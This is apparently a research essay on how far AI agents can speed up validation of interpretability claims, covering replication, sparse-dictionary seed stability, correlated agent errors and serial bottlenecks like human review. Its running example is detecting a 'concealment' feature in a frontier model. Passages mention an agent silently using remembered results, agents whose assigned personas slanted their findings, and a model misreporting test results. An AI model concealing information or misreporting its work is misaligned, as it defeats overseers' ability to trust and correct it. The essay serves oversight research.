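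More reviewers may be affordable. At the 2.2 hours per claim that Bai and colleagues measured, checking all 50 claims each week would take 110 hours, or about three people working full time. If each claim needed two days, closer to the effort in Kirgis and colleagues' study, it would take 20 people. The time per claim depends mostly on whether the reviewer judges only if the experiments support the claim, or also if they were the right experiments to run.

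A laboratory can learn what its check discards by having reviewers read a few randomly chosen rejected claims. In the example, 8 of the 35 claims that the useful check rejects each week are sound. Using one reading slot a week, reviewers would find about two sound claims in ten weeks, and the laboratory would give up eight validated claims. Two is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but a laboratory using the random check would find about four in the same period, which might be enough to make it suspect the check.

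## Can replication be done in parallel?

Most replication can be done in parallel because each replication is a separate experiment. Some replications can start before the original result exists. How much time a team saves depends on which kind of replication it needs, and researchers use the word for at least four things.

### Four kinds of replication

| Kind | What it rules out | Cost | Earliest start |
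|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Misreported numbers, missing files, steps the code never ran | Small if the team saved its activations and dictionary | When the code is finished |
| Repeat with a new random seed | A result that depended on a lucky starting point | One more training run per seed | Together with the original |
| Rebuild the method from its description | Bugs in the original code, choices the report leaves out | The original's computing, plus writing and debugging new code | When the plan is written |
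| Test the claim on another model | A finding peculiar to one model | New activations and usually a new dictionary | When the claim is stated and the other model exists |

Rerunning the code for the concealment claim would show whether it reproduces the reported numbers, but it would also repeat any mistake in the code. Bai and colleagues tested 30 pieces of interpretability research and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them, mostly because some of the code didn't run properly.

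Rebuilding the method is a stricter test, and it is best started early. An agent that works from the written plan before any results exist can't steer its version towards the expected answer. The plan has to be complete, though, and nobody can write a plan for an unexpected feature until someone has found it.

The best figures on how often agents succeed come from general machine learning. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models on reproducing one result from each of 100 conference papers, with one attempt per model at each result and the criteria for success fixed in advance. For papers released with code, data and weights, the best model reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate was 27% without weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% without code. Each group contains different papers, so missing material may not explain the whole drop.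 Stronger models than the four tested already existed when the benchmark appeared.

More GPU time would not have helped much, since failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

These rates make a failed replication weak evidence against a claim. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of sound results and 5% of unsound ones. A success then multiplies the odds that the claim is sound by about 8, while a failure reduces them by only about 38%. A laboratory that rejected every claim its agents couldn't reproduce would reject 59% of the sound ones.

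### Why the seed matters

Before training, a program fills a dictionary with random directions determined by a number called the seed. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and the starting directions influence which one training produces.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed, and matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both lay within about 45° of those of the same counterpart. The proportion of shared features was 42% for autoencoders with about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for those with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

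The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful, possibly including one for concealment. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started all of its original Gemma Scope dictionaries from the same seed, so comparing them would not solve this problem.

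If a second dictionary has no concealment feature, the feature in the first may be an accident of training, or the second may divide the same information differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

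The unstable features, those in the last group, were active less often, responded mostly to word fragments and punctuation, and contributed little to reconstructing the activations. But together they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every dictionary. In a synthetic test where some of the known features shared a two-dimensional plane, dictionaries from different seeds found the plane but disagreed about the directions within it. So a missing counterpart doesn't refute a claim about a feature, and a team should also check whether some combination of the second dictionary's features does the same job.

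Training dictionaries again with new seeds can also reveal a fault that label scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models, but hardly any features reappeared across seeds.

Researchers have tried several ways to make dictionaries agree:

- Longer training reduces the unstable share, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion activations.
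- An older kind of sparsity penalty cuts the share below 1%, but the dictionary then explains 83% to 86% of the variance, compared with 89% in the main setting.
- Pooling collects the features from several dictionaries, removes near-duplicates and starts a new dictionary from the ones that reappear most often. After brief further training, it rebuilds activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

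Pooling adds a short serial step because it can't begin until the separate runs finish. It could also discard the feature a team cares about, since rare features, which probably include concealment, are more likely to be unstable.

Replication runs add almost no elapsed time, because a team with enough GPUs can train all the seeds at once, and comparing the finished dictionaries is quick. A few seeds are often enough to distinguish features that nearly always reappear from those that reappear much less often. With three extra dictionaries, a feature that reappears 95% of the time has an 86% chance of turning up in all of them, while one that reappears half the time has a 12.5% chance. But running the seeds in parallel means starting them all before anyone knows whether the first will find anything worth replicating, so some of the computing will be wasted.

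### Reproducing published explanations

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay and colleagues had agents try to reproduce findings from six published circuit analyses. Most of a circuit's components are attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

| Task | Model | Components in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Name who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads |
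| Name who receives something | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
| Complete a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads and 4 other sub-layers |
| Predict an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads |
| Give the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads |
| Say what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads |

For each task, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and the list of components. After it investigated them, a second step grouped the components by function. GPT-5 then judged which of the published explanations each answer matched. The agent studied each component separately, so all 143 investigations could in principle run at once, but the grouping had to wait until they finished.

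The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but they seldom all matched. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass, did about as well. Either designing experiments added little on these tasks, or comparing final answers doesn't measure what it added.

Haklay and colleagues give several reasons not to read much into a match, one of which is that the model may remember the published result. When asked about the first task, Claude listed the heads in the GPT-2 circuit and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the task while working on it, so a reader of its reports would not have known.

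Guessing is harder to rule out than recall. Claude showed no sign of remembering the analysis of the box task, but it could still propose a mechanism much like the published one. Researchers have described only a few kinds of mechanism in small models, so a plausible guess is often close.

The published explanation can also be wrong, as with the "previous-token head" that fitted only 42% of examples. An agent then gains a point for repeating the error and loses one for correcting it.

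Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude relied on the evidence or on its memory by mixing shuffled numbers into the experimental results for the first task. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled numbers made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The fall shows that Claude didn't simply recite the paper. Accuracy may have held up until then because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

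They also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They used such swaps to score how well each grouping held together, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the five tasks reported, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The agent's groups scored better than random ones but usually worse than the published ones, which also scored fairly low.

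### Are copies of one model independent?

How much Goodfire's kind of replication, agreement between several agents, is worth depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The design follows an earlier study in which 164 teams of human researchers spent about 27 person-years on a similar exercise. The agents finished three rounds of work in about 25 hours for $1,558.

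The agents disagreed about many results, but they tried fewer approaches than the human teams had. All 150 chose the same basic way to estimate a trend, and none used a method that 58% of the human teams had used. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. The choice of measure also depended heavily on the model. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one family of measures, and every agent running Claude Opus used another. So when fifty Opus agents choose the same measure, that is little more evidence for the measure than one agent choosing it.

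Contact between agents made their agreement even less informative. In trial runs where Gao and Xiao didn't isolate the agents, some found and copied others' work. Later, after reading the five top-rated reports, many agents switched to the measures those reports used, and Gao and Xiao could find no analytical reason for the change.

A formula from survey statistics puts a number on this. If the errors of $N$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$, the judges are worth

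$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/N}$$

independent ones. The second form is Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the serial share, so adding judges can't raise the number above $1/\rho$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured $\rho$ for nine language models from seven families by comparing their judgments of whether one sentence follows from another with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and a thousand like them would be worth about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who were individually as accurate would almost never all be wrong together.

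Replicators built on models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers, so better replicators may also be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten model judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

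Rerunning a single model adds even less. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy (2026)*, Claude predicted how individual people would vote and gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of them.

Copies of one model can disagree if their instructions differ enough. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths (2026)*, agents assigned different personas often drew opposite conclusions from the same data, in line with their assigned beliefs. Independent AI reviewers passed 86% of the reports, so review seldom exposed the slant. A laboratory could tell half its agents to expect a concealment feature and the other half to expect none. Agreement between the two halves would be better evidence than agreement among agents with identical instructions.

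The correlations above all come from tasks where a model only gives a judgement. An agent that replicates an interpretability claim also runs experiments, and a new seed or batch of prompts gives it new data regardless of what it believes. Shared errors are more likely to affect which experiments the agents choose and how they interpret the results. If every copy forgets to steer with a random feature as a control, running more copies won't fix the omission. Nobody appears to have measured $\rho$ for agents that replicate interpretability research.

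### Reproducing the old result first

SplatLab, a research system for computer vision, begins with replication, which usually comes after a finding. It works on 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small translucent blobs so that a computer can draw it from any angle. Its agents copy a published method and try to improve it only after confirming that their copy matches the published results (Jain and Chandraker, 2026). Without this check, an apparent improvement might only mean that the agents had rebuilt the old method badly.

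In a test without the requirement for a verified starting point, 9 of 16 winning methods failed to reproduce, missing by more than 1 decibel on the usual measure of image quality. None failed when the requirement was in place. A rerun of one small improvement, originally 0.18 decibels, with five seeds gave 0.23 ± 0.09 decibels.

Each run had a limit of 24 to 48 hours and used between 2 and 36 GPU-hours. Sixteen runs produced five verified improvements, five marginal ones, five contributions of other kinds and one failure. Jain and Chandraker say the system compresses months of a graduate student's work into days, but this is an estimate, since they report no timed comparison with a student. It also leaves out the work earlier projects did to build the tools that turn papers into verified code. Without such tools, they say, leading models reproduce only about 5% of the papers in a 30-paper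 test.

Reproducing the old result first adds a serial step at the start of a project, but a team can do it in advance, and many agents can then build on the same verified copy. For the concealment claim, the team could run its whole procedure on an earlier checkpoint and check that it recovers a known result. If the team found a fault at that stage, it would have to repeat only the test run, whereas the same fault on the new checkpoint could spoil every result that depended on the faulty step.

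### Who can replicate a claim about a closed model?

Anyone can download the models behind the six circuits, so anyone with enough computing power can check those claims. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude Mythos private. Outsiders using its ordinary interface can see the text it writes but not its activations, so they can't train a dictionary on them or turn a feature down.

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can replicate | What they can't check |
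|---|---|---|
| Text replies only | Whether the model conceals things when the claim predicts it will | Whether the feature has anything to do with it |
| Recorded activations | Dictionary training with new seeds, feature labels, probes | Causal interventions |
| Permission to run experiments on the developer's machines | Nearly everything | Checkpoints the developer doesn't offer |
| Nothing, but a similar open model exists | Whether the method works elsewhere | The claim itself |

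When a paper in RECLAIM came without weights, the agents could train the model again. That isn't an option for a frontier model, because few outsiders could afford it. A second training run would also produce different weights, and the concealment claim is about one particular checkpoint.

A company can ask a second internal team to replicate a claim without seeing the first team's work. If both teams use agents that run on the company's own models, they may make the same errors. Claims about concealment raise a further problem because the agents would be closely related to the model under suspicion. Using another company's agents would avoid some of these problems, but it would mean giving a competitor's model access to weights or activations.

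Outside replication could run at the same time as the developer's own work if outsiders got access to a snapshot on the day the developer's researchers did. The remaining delay would come from agreeing on terms and securing the weights, which the two sides could settle before the snapshot exists. There seems to be no published case of an outside team replicating a claim about the internals of a closed frontier model, so nobody can yet say how long it takes.

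## Which steps limit the speedup when the whole chain is put together?

No laboratory seems to have published timings for a complete validation project, so the durations in the schedule below are invented. A team wants to validate ten claims about one model. The project takes 40 weeks with one agent, one reviewer and all the steps done one after another.

| Work | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Work that agents can divide (labelling, interventions, writing up) | 30 |
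| Training the dictionary | 3 |
| Training testbed models | 2 |
| Human review, at two working days per claim | 4 |
| Retraining the dictionary for replication | 1 |

The last four rows add up to 10 weeks that extra agents can't shorten. By Amdahl's law, ten agents finish in 13 weeks, which is 3.1 times faster. A hundred agents finish in 10.3 weeks, or 3.9 times faster, and no number of agents can make the project more than 4 times faster.

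Real teams would probably do worse. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of language models on tasks whose parts depended on one another to different degrees. Extra agents brought almost no improvement on mostly sequential tasks. Even on tasks made of independent parts, the speedup stayed significantly below the Amdahl's law limit.

The next table assumes that the divisible work takes no time at all and changes one serial step at a time.

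| Change | Dictionary | Testbed | Review | Replication | Weeks left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Testbed ready beforehand | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Dictionary training halved | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Review halved | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 5.0 |
| All three improvements | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Five times as many claims | 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 26 | 1.5 |

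No single improvement raises the limit above 5, because the other steps still take their full time. The three together raise it to 8.9.

The last row is the only one in which agents make the project slower. They produce fifty claims instead of ten, and although all fifty use the same dictionary and testbed, the reviewer still needs two days for each. The speedup of 1.5 compares this larger project with the original one. If the team wanted fifty validated claims, one agent would have needed 176 weeks, so the speedup by Gustafson's measure would be 6.8. The team's output rises from 1 validated claim a week to 1.9, but it can't exceed 2.5, the most one reviewer can read in a week. Anyone waiting for one of the original ten claims is worse off, because that claim may now be behind forty others in the review queue.

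### How realistic are the durations?

The 30 weeks of divisible work is the least certain figure. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research runs without human advice, in which the agents produced a first draft after 6.5 to 11.7 active hours. In one run, the agent spent up to 6.3 more hours waiting for usage limits to reset. A first draft is far from a validated claim, and nobody has published how long one agent needs to run all the tests on an interpretability claim.

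This uncertainty affects the speedup more than the finishing time. If one agent needed only 6 weeks for the divisible work, it would finish the project in 16 weeks, and extra agents could make the project at most 1.6 times faster because the serial steps would still take 10 weeks. The 10 weeks is therefore more useful than the speedup for planning around a deadline.

Three weeks for a dictionary is long compared with published runs on small open models. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 13 minutes for 50 million tokens on one H100. Chanin needed about 3 hours for 300 million tokens and 12 hours for 1.5 billion, also on an H100. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on an older A100. It would take 21 of these day-long runs in a row to fill three weeks.

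The three weeks are more plausible for frontier models. The GPT-4o dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* was trained on 136 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Gao and colleagues used for their GPT-4 dictionary. At 0.045 seconds per update, the fastest of the earlier timings, the run would take 13 hours with batches of 131,072 tokens (about a million updates) or 17 days with batches of 4,096 (33 million updates). A dictionary with 2.1 million features would also need many more chips to reach that rate. The paper lists its training settings but not the elapsed time, and no other measured time for a frontier dictionary seems to be public.

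Evaluating dictionaries can take more computation than training them. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a standard set of eight tests takes about 110 minutes per dictionary on one consumer GPU, after 152 minutes of preparation. Chanin used 500 to 650 GPU-hours to evaluate dictionaries trained on language models and about 84 to train them, because he tested each one at many points during its training. The schedule counts the tests as divisible work because they are independent, but this is right only for a team with enough GPUs to run them at the same time.

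The published training times for testbeds are also much shorter than the two weeks in the schedule. Gupta and colleagues usually took 1 to 8 hours to train each small network with a known algorithm. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reports about 30 minutes to train and evaluate a toy model, and Chanin trained each of his 35 dictionaries on synthetic data in 20 to 30 minutes. No published figure includes the time for design and rounds of repair, so the two weeks are a guess.

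The only measurement of review time in interpretability comes from Bai and colleagues, who recorded 2.2 hours per piece of research. At that pace, one person could check the ten claims in about three working days, which would cut the serial steps from 10 weeks to about 6.5 and make dictionary training the longest step. The schedule allows two days per claim so that the reviewer can also consider whether the team ran the right experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found that experts took days to grade a whole paper carefully. The depth of review alone can therefore change which step is longest, and no study has measured how deep it needs to be for a claim that a release depends on.

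The week for replication is more than enough when the model is small, because retraining takes minutes or hours, as the original run did. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports about 114 hours on two GPUs for 90 dictionaries, 30 for each of three small models. For a frontier model, the retraining time is unknown, as is the time to train the first dictionary.

The schedule starts when the model already exists, so it omits any time spent waiting for a checkpoint. That starting point is realistic for some teams but not others.

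### How the order changes with the team and the question

The step that takes up most of the critical path limits the speedup most. The order below is inferred from these timings because nobody has measured all the steps in one project.

| Rank | Laboratory with ample compute | Outside group with little compute | One urgent question about a newly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human review | Dictionary sweeps and evaluation | Waiting for the checkpoint |
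| 2 | Testbed | Testbed | Dictionary training or updating |
| 3 | Dictionary training | Human review | Human review |
| 4 | Replication | Replication | Replication |
| 5 | Checkpoint | Checkpoint, if the model is open | Testbed, if built in advance |

A laboratory with thousands of chips can use larger batches and train the replication dictionaries at the same time as the first one. Suppose this cuts dictionary training from three weeks to half a week and removes the separate week for replication. The serial steps then take 6.5 weeks, of which review takes 4. More chips can't shorten review, and more agents lengthen it if they bring more claims. The testbed is the second-largest limit because its rounds of repair depend on somebody noticing what is wrong.

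In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a short description of a topic, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that they would need months to review it all, and they found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those whom AI had made faster spent over a quarter of the hours they saved on checking its results. Neither source concerns interpretability.

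Haklay and colleagues consider manual evaluation in interpretability too slow to be practical for automated research. Their alternative, comparison with published explanations, can replace a reviewer only when the answer has already been published.

When a group has only one or two GPUs, much of the work that could otherwise be split among agents can't be, because their experiments wait for the same chips. Shabalin and Piotrowski's whole project, with a typical training run of about three hours, would keep a single GPU busy day and night for six to seven weeks, whether one agent or ten worked on it.

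Storage also limits small groups. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders that cover several layers at once, lets independent workers record activations in parallel, but the recordings typically take up several terabytes. Compression reduces this by a factor of up to 3.6. A group without enough disk space can recompute activations during training, but this uses GPU time each time the activations are needed.

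For a small group, the testbed is the second-biggest limit because training a collection like that of Gupta and colleagues could occupy the group's only GPU for weeks, and a 70-billion-parameter model with a planted secret would need far more hardware. Review drops to third because a group that can run few experiments also produces few claims to review.

Such a group can avoid most of the first row by studying a model with published dictionaries. Google DeepMind released its Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for this kind of reuse. McDougall and colleagues also include versions with different random seeds for one combination of size and sparsity at four depths in each model, so a group can check, without training anything, whether a feature reappears. The testbed or review then becomes the limiting step. However, the group can study only the models and layers the release covers. If the claim concerns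 a closed model, getting the checkpoint becomes the limiting step, and the group may never get it.

When a model has just finished training, the team needs an answer to one question, such as whether the model has a concealment feature. It can send that claim to the front of the review queue, which cuts review from four weeks to two working days. The limiting step is waiting for the checkpoint, and then dictionary training once it arrives.

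Suppose the testbed is ready, the team starts the replication run together with the main one, and the agents' work takes no time. If the team has to train a new dictionary, that takes three weeks and review takes two days, so the answer arrives about three and a half weeks after the checkpoint. If a dictionary from an earlier checkpoint still fits, the answer takes only the two days of review. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so the fit of the old dictionary could determine whether the answer arrives before the next model.

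### Preparing before the checkpoint

Preparing the testbed in advance saves two weeks in the schedule, and preparing a dictionary can save three more. But later training could change the model enough to spoil the preparation.

*SAEPO* (2026) kept a dictionary fixed while a model trained on mathematics and code with reinforcement learning. Reassuringly, between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 features most frequently active before training were still in the top 1,000 afterward.

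*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found more change. The overlap between the features active before and after training, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, fell to 0.716. The paper describes this as a turnover of about 28%, but if the two sets are the same size, only about 17% of the original features dropped out. Some of the turnover may also reflect the dictionary and not the model, because the dictionary fit poorly from the start. It left 52% of the variation in the base model's activations unexplained, and this rose only to 54%.

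Neither result provides much evidence about a feature that is active as rarely as a concealment feature probably is. But the second paper helps a team choose which layers to examine, because the largest change in any feature was nearly five times as great at layer 27, near the output, as at layers 6 and 13.

Repeated retraining adds to the problem. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed two families of models through five generations, each trained on text from the one before, and found that the original dictionary fitted each generation worse than the last. The fit declined more than in comparison models that continued training on real data, and the decline was also larger in later layers. The paper suggests trying to adapt an old dictionary to the new model before discarding it. Each family had only one training run, and a real sequence of releases may drift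 less because developers don't train their models on unfiltered output alone.

If the old dictionary fits the new checkpoint badly and the team notices, it loses little time. It can test the fit within hours and, if necessary, start the three-week training run that it would have needed anyway. If the chance of a bad fit is one in three, preparation cuts the expected training time after the checkpoint from three weeks to one. An unnoticed misfit is more dangerous, because the team may conclude that the new model has no concealment feature when the old dictionary just can't represent it.

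### Overlapping steps

Overlapping means starting a step before the one it depends on has finished. For example, a team might give reviewers results from an old dictionary while the new one trains. In the invented schedule, training takes three weeks and review takes four, so doing them in order takes seven.

| What happens to the early results | Elapsed time | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 7 weeks | 4 weeks |
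| The new dictionary confirms them | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The new dictionary contradicts them, and the team notices at once | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| The new dictionary contradicts them, and the team notices when review ends | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

If the team always checks at once and the early results fail half the time, the expected duration is 5.5 weeks rather than seven. But the reviewer also spends 5.5 weeks instead of four on ten claims, so a laboratory with a queue validates 1.8 claims a week instead of 2.5. Overlap therefore suits a single urgent claim better than a steady stream. If the team notices problems only at the end, overlap still saves time on average as long as the early results fail less than three quarters of the time.

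There appear to be no studies of overlap between tasks in interpretability, but product development researchers have studied it for decades. *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering* presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between the time saved by overlapping two tasks and the rework caused by starting from preliminary information. Frequent communication between the two teams reduces the rework but also takes time.

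In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, Terwiesch and Loch (1999) studied 140 completed projects in several electronics industries and found that overlap shortened projects more when the organisation could settle the main uncertainties early. A validation team could do this by rerunning the key interventions on the new checkpoint before any reviewer starts reading. *Cooperative Planning, Uncertainty, and Managerial Control in Concurrent Design* surveyed 120 projects in healthcare and telecommunications that redesigned a business process while building the computer system for it. Planning the process and the system together reduced rework in both.

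*A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (Pessoa, Naess and colleagues, 2025) simulated an oil and gas research project with 15 tasks and a team of five. The project took 88 weeks when the tasks could run in parallel and 208 weeks when they had to run one after another. The parallel version was faster even though it spent 25 task-weeks on rework, compared with 3 for the sequential version. Increasing the team from one person to four cut the parallel project from 377 weeks to 88, but a team of ten took 89.

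Pessoa and colleagues call their model a proof of concept, and its numbers are rough. The text gives 72 and 171 weeks for a comparison that the tables put at 88 and 208, though the ratio is about the same. The model also understates the risk for validation because it treats parallel tasks as independent, whereas a claim about a feature is worthless if the dictionary it came from is bad.

Overlap also assumes that agents will drop an early result when later evidence contradicts it. One of the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested had set aside 42 hours for open exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. Neither team of agents was short of time, so an agent working from preliminary results under a deadline may be even more inclined to keep them.

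### Screening and choosing claims

An automatic check before review shortens the reviewer's part of the critical path. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that compares a paper's claims with the literature, runs the paper's code and gives reviewers a report. In a trial with 36 papers, reviewers who used the report spent 74.1% less time and found 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 when they worked alone. The same reduction in time would cut review in this schedule from four weeks to about one, leaving seven weeks of serial steps and raising the limit on the speedup to 5.7.

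The trial wasn't specific to interpretability, and reviewers who find more problems don't necessarily reach the right verdict. Reviewers who start from a report may also look less hard for problems it leaves out. In interpretability, these may often be mistakes about what a result means, which the agent of Bai and colleagues tended to miss. A screen that only gives the reviewer more information is safer than one that rejects claims before a reviewer reads them, but it saves less time when there are many claims.

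In theory, only about one week of serial work remains if the testbed is ready, an old dictionary and its replications still fit the new model, and review is cut as in the FactReview trial. Adding agents would then speed up the project again. Ten agents would finish in about 4 weeks, 10 times faster than the original project, and a hundred would finish in 1.3 weeks, 30 times faster. These speedups require all the measures to work at once. A bad fit between the dictionary and the new model would alone add back three weeks.

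The remaining option is to review only the claims that the release decision depends on. If agents produce 50 claims and 10 of them matter to the decision, review takes 4 weeks instead of 20. The team has to choose the 10 before it sees the results, or it may pick the ones that look reassuring.

The drawback is that nobody reads the other forty. If one of them is a warning that nobody thought to ask about, such as a feature that is active when the model misreports its own test results, a reviewer who also reads four of the forty at random has a 10% chance of finding it and spends eight more working days reading. An automatic check that ranks the forty by how alarming they would be if true could improve that chance, provided it ranks the warning near the top.
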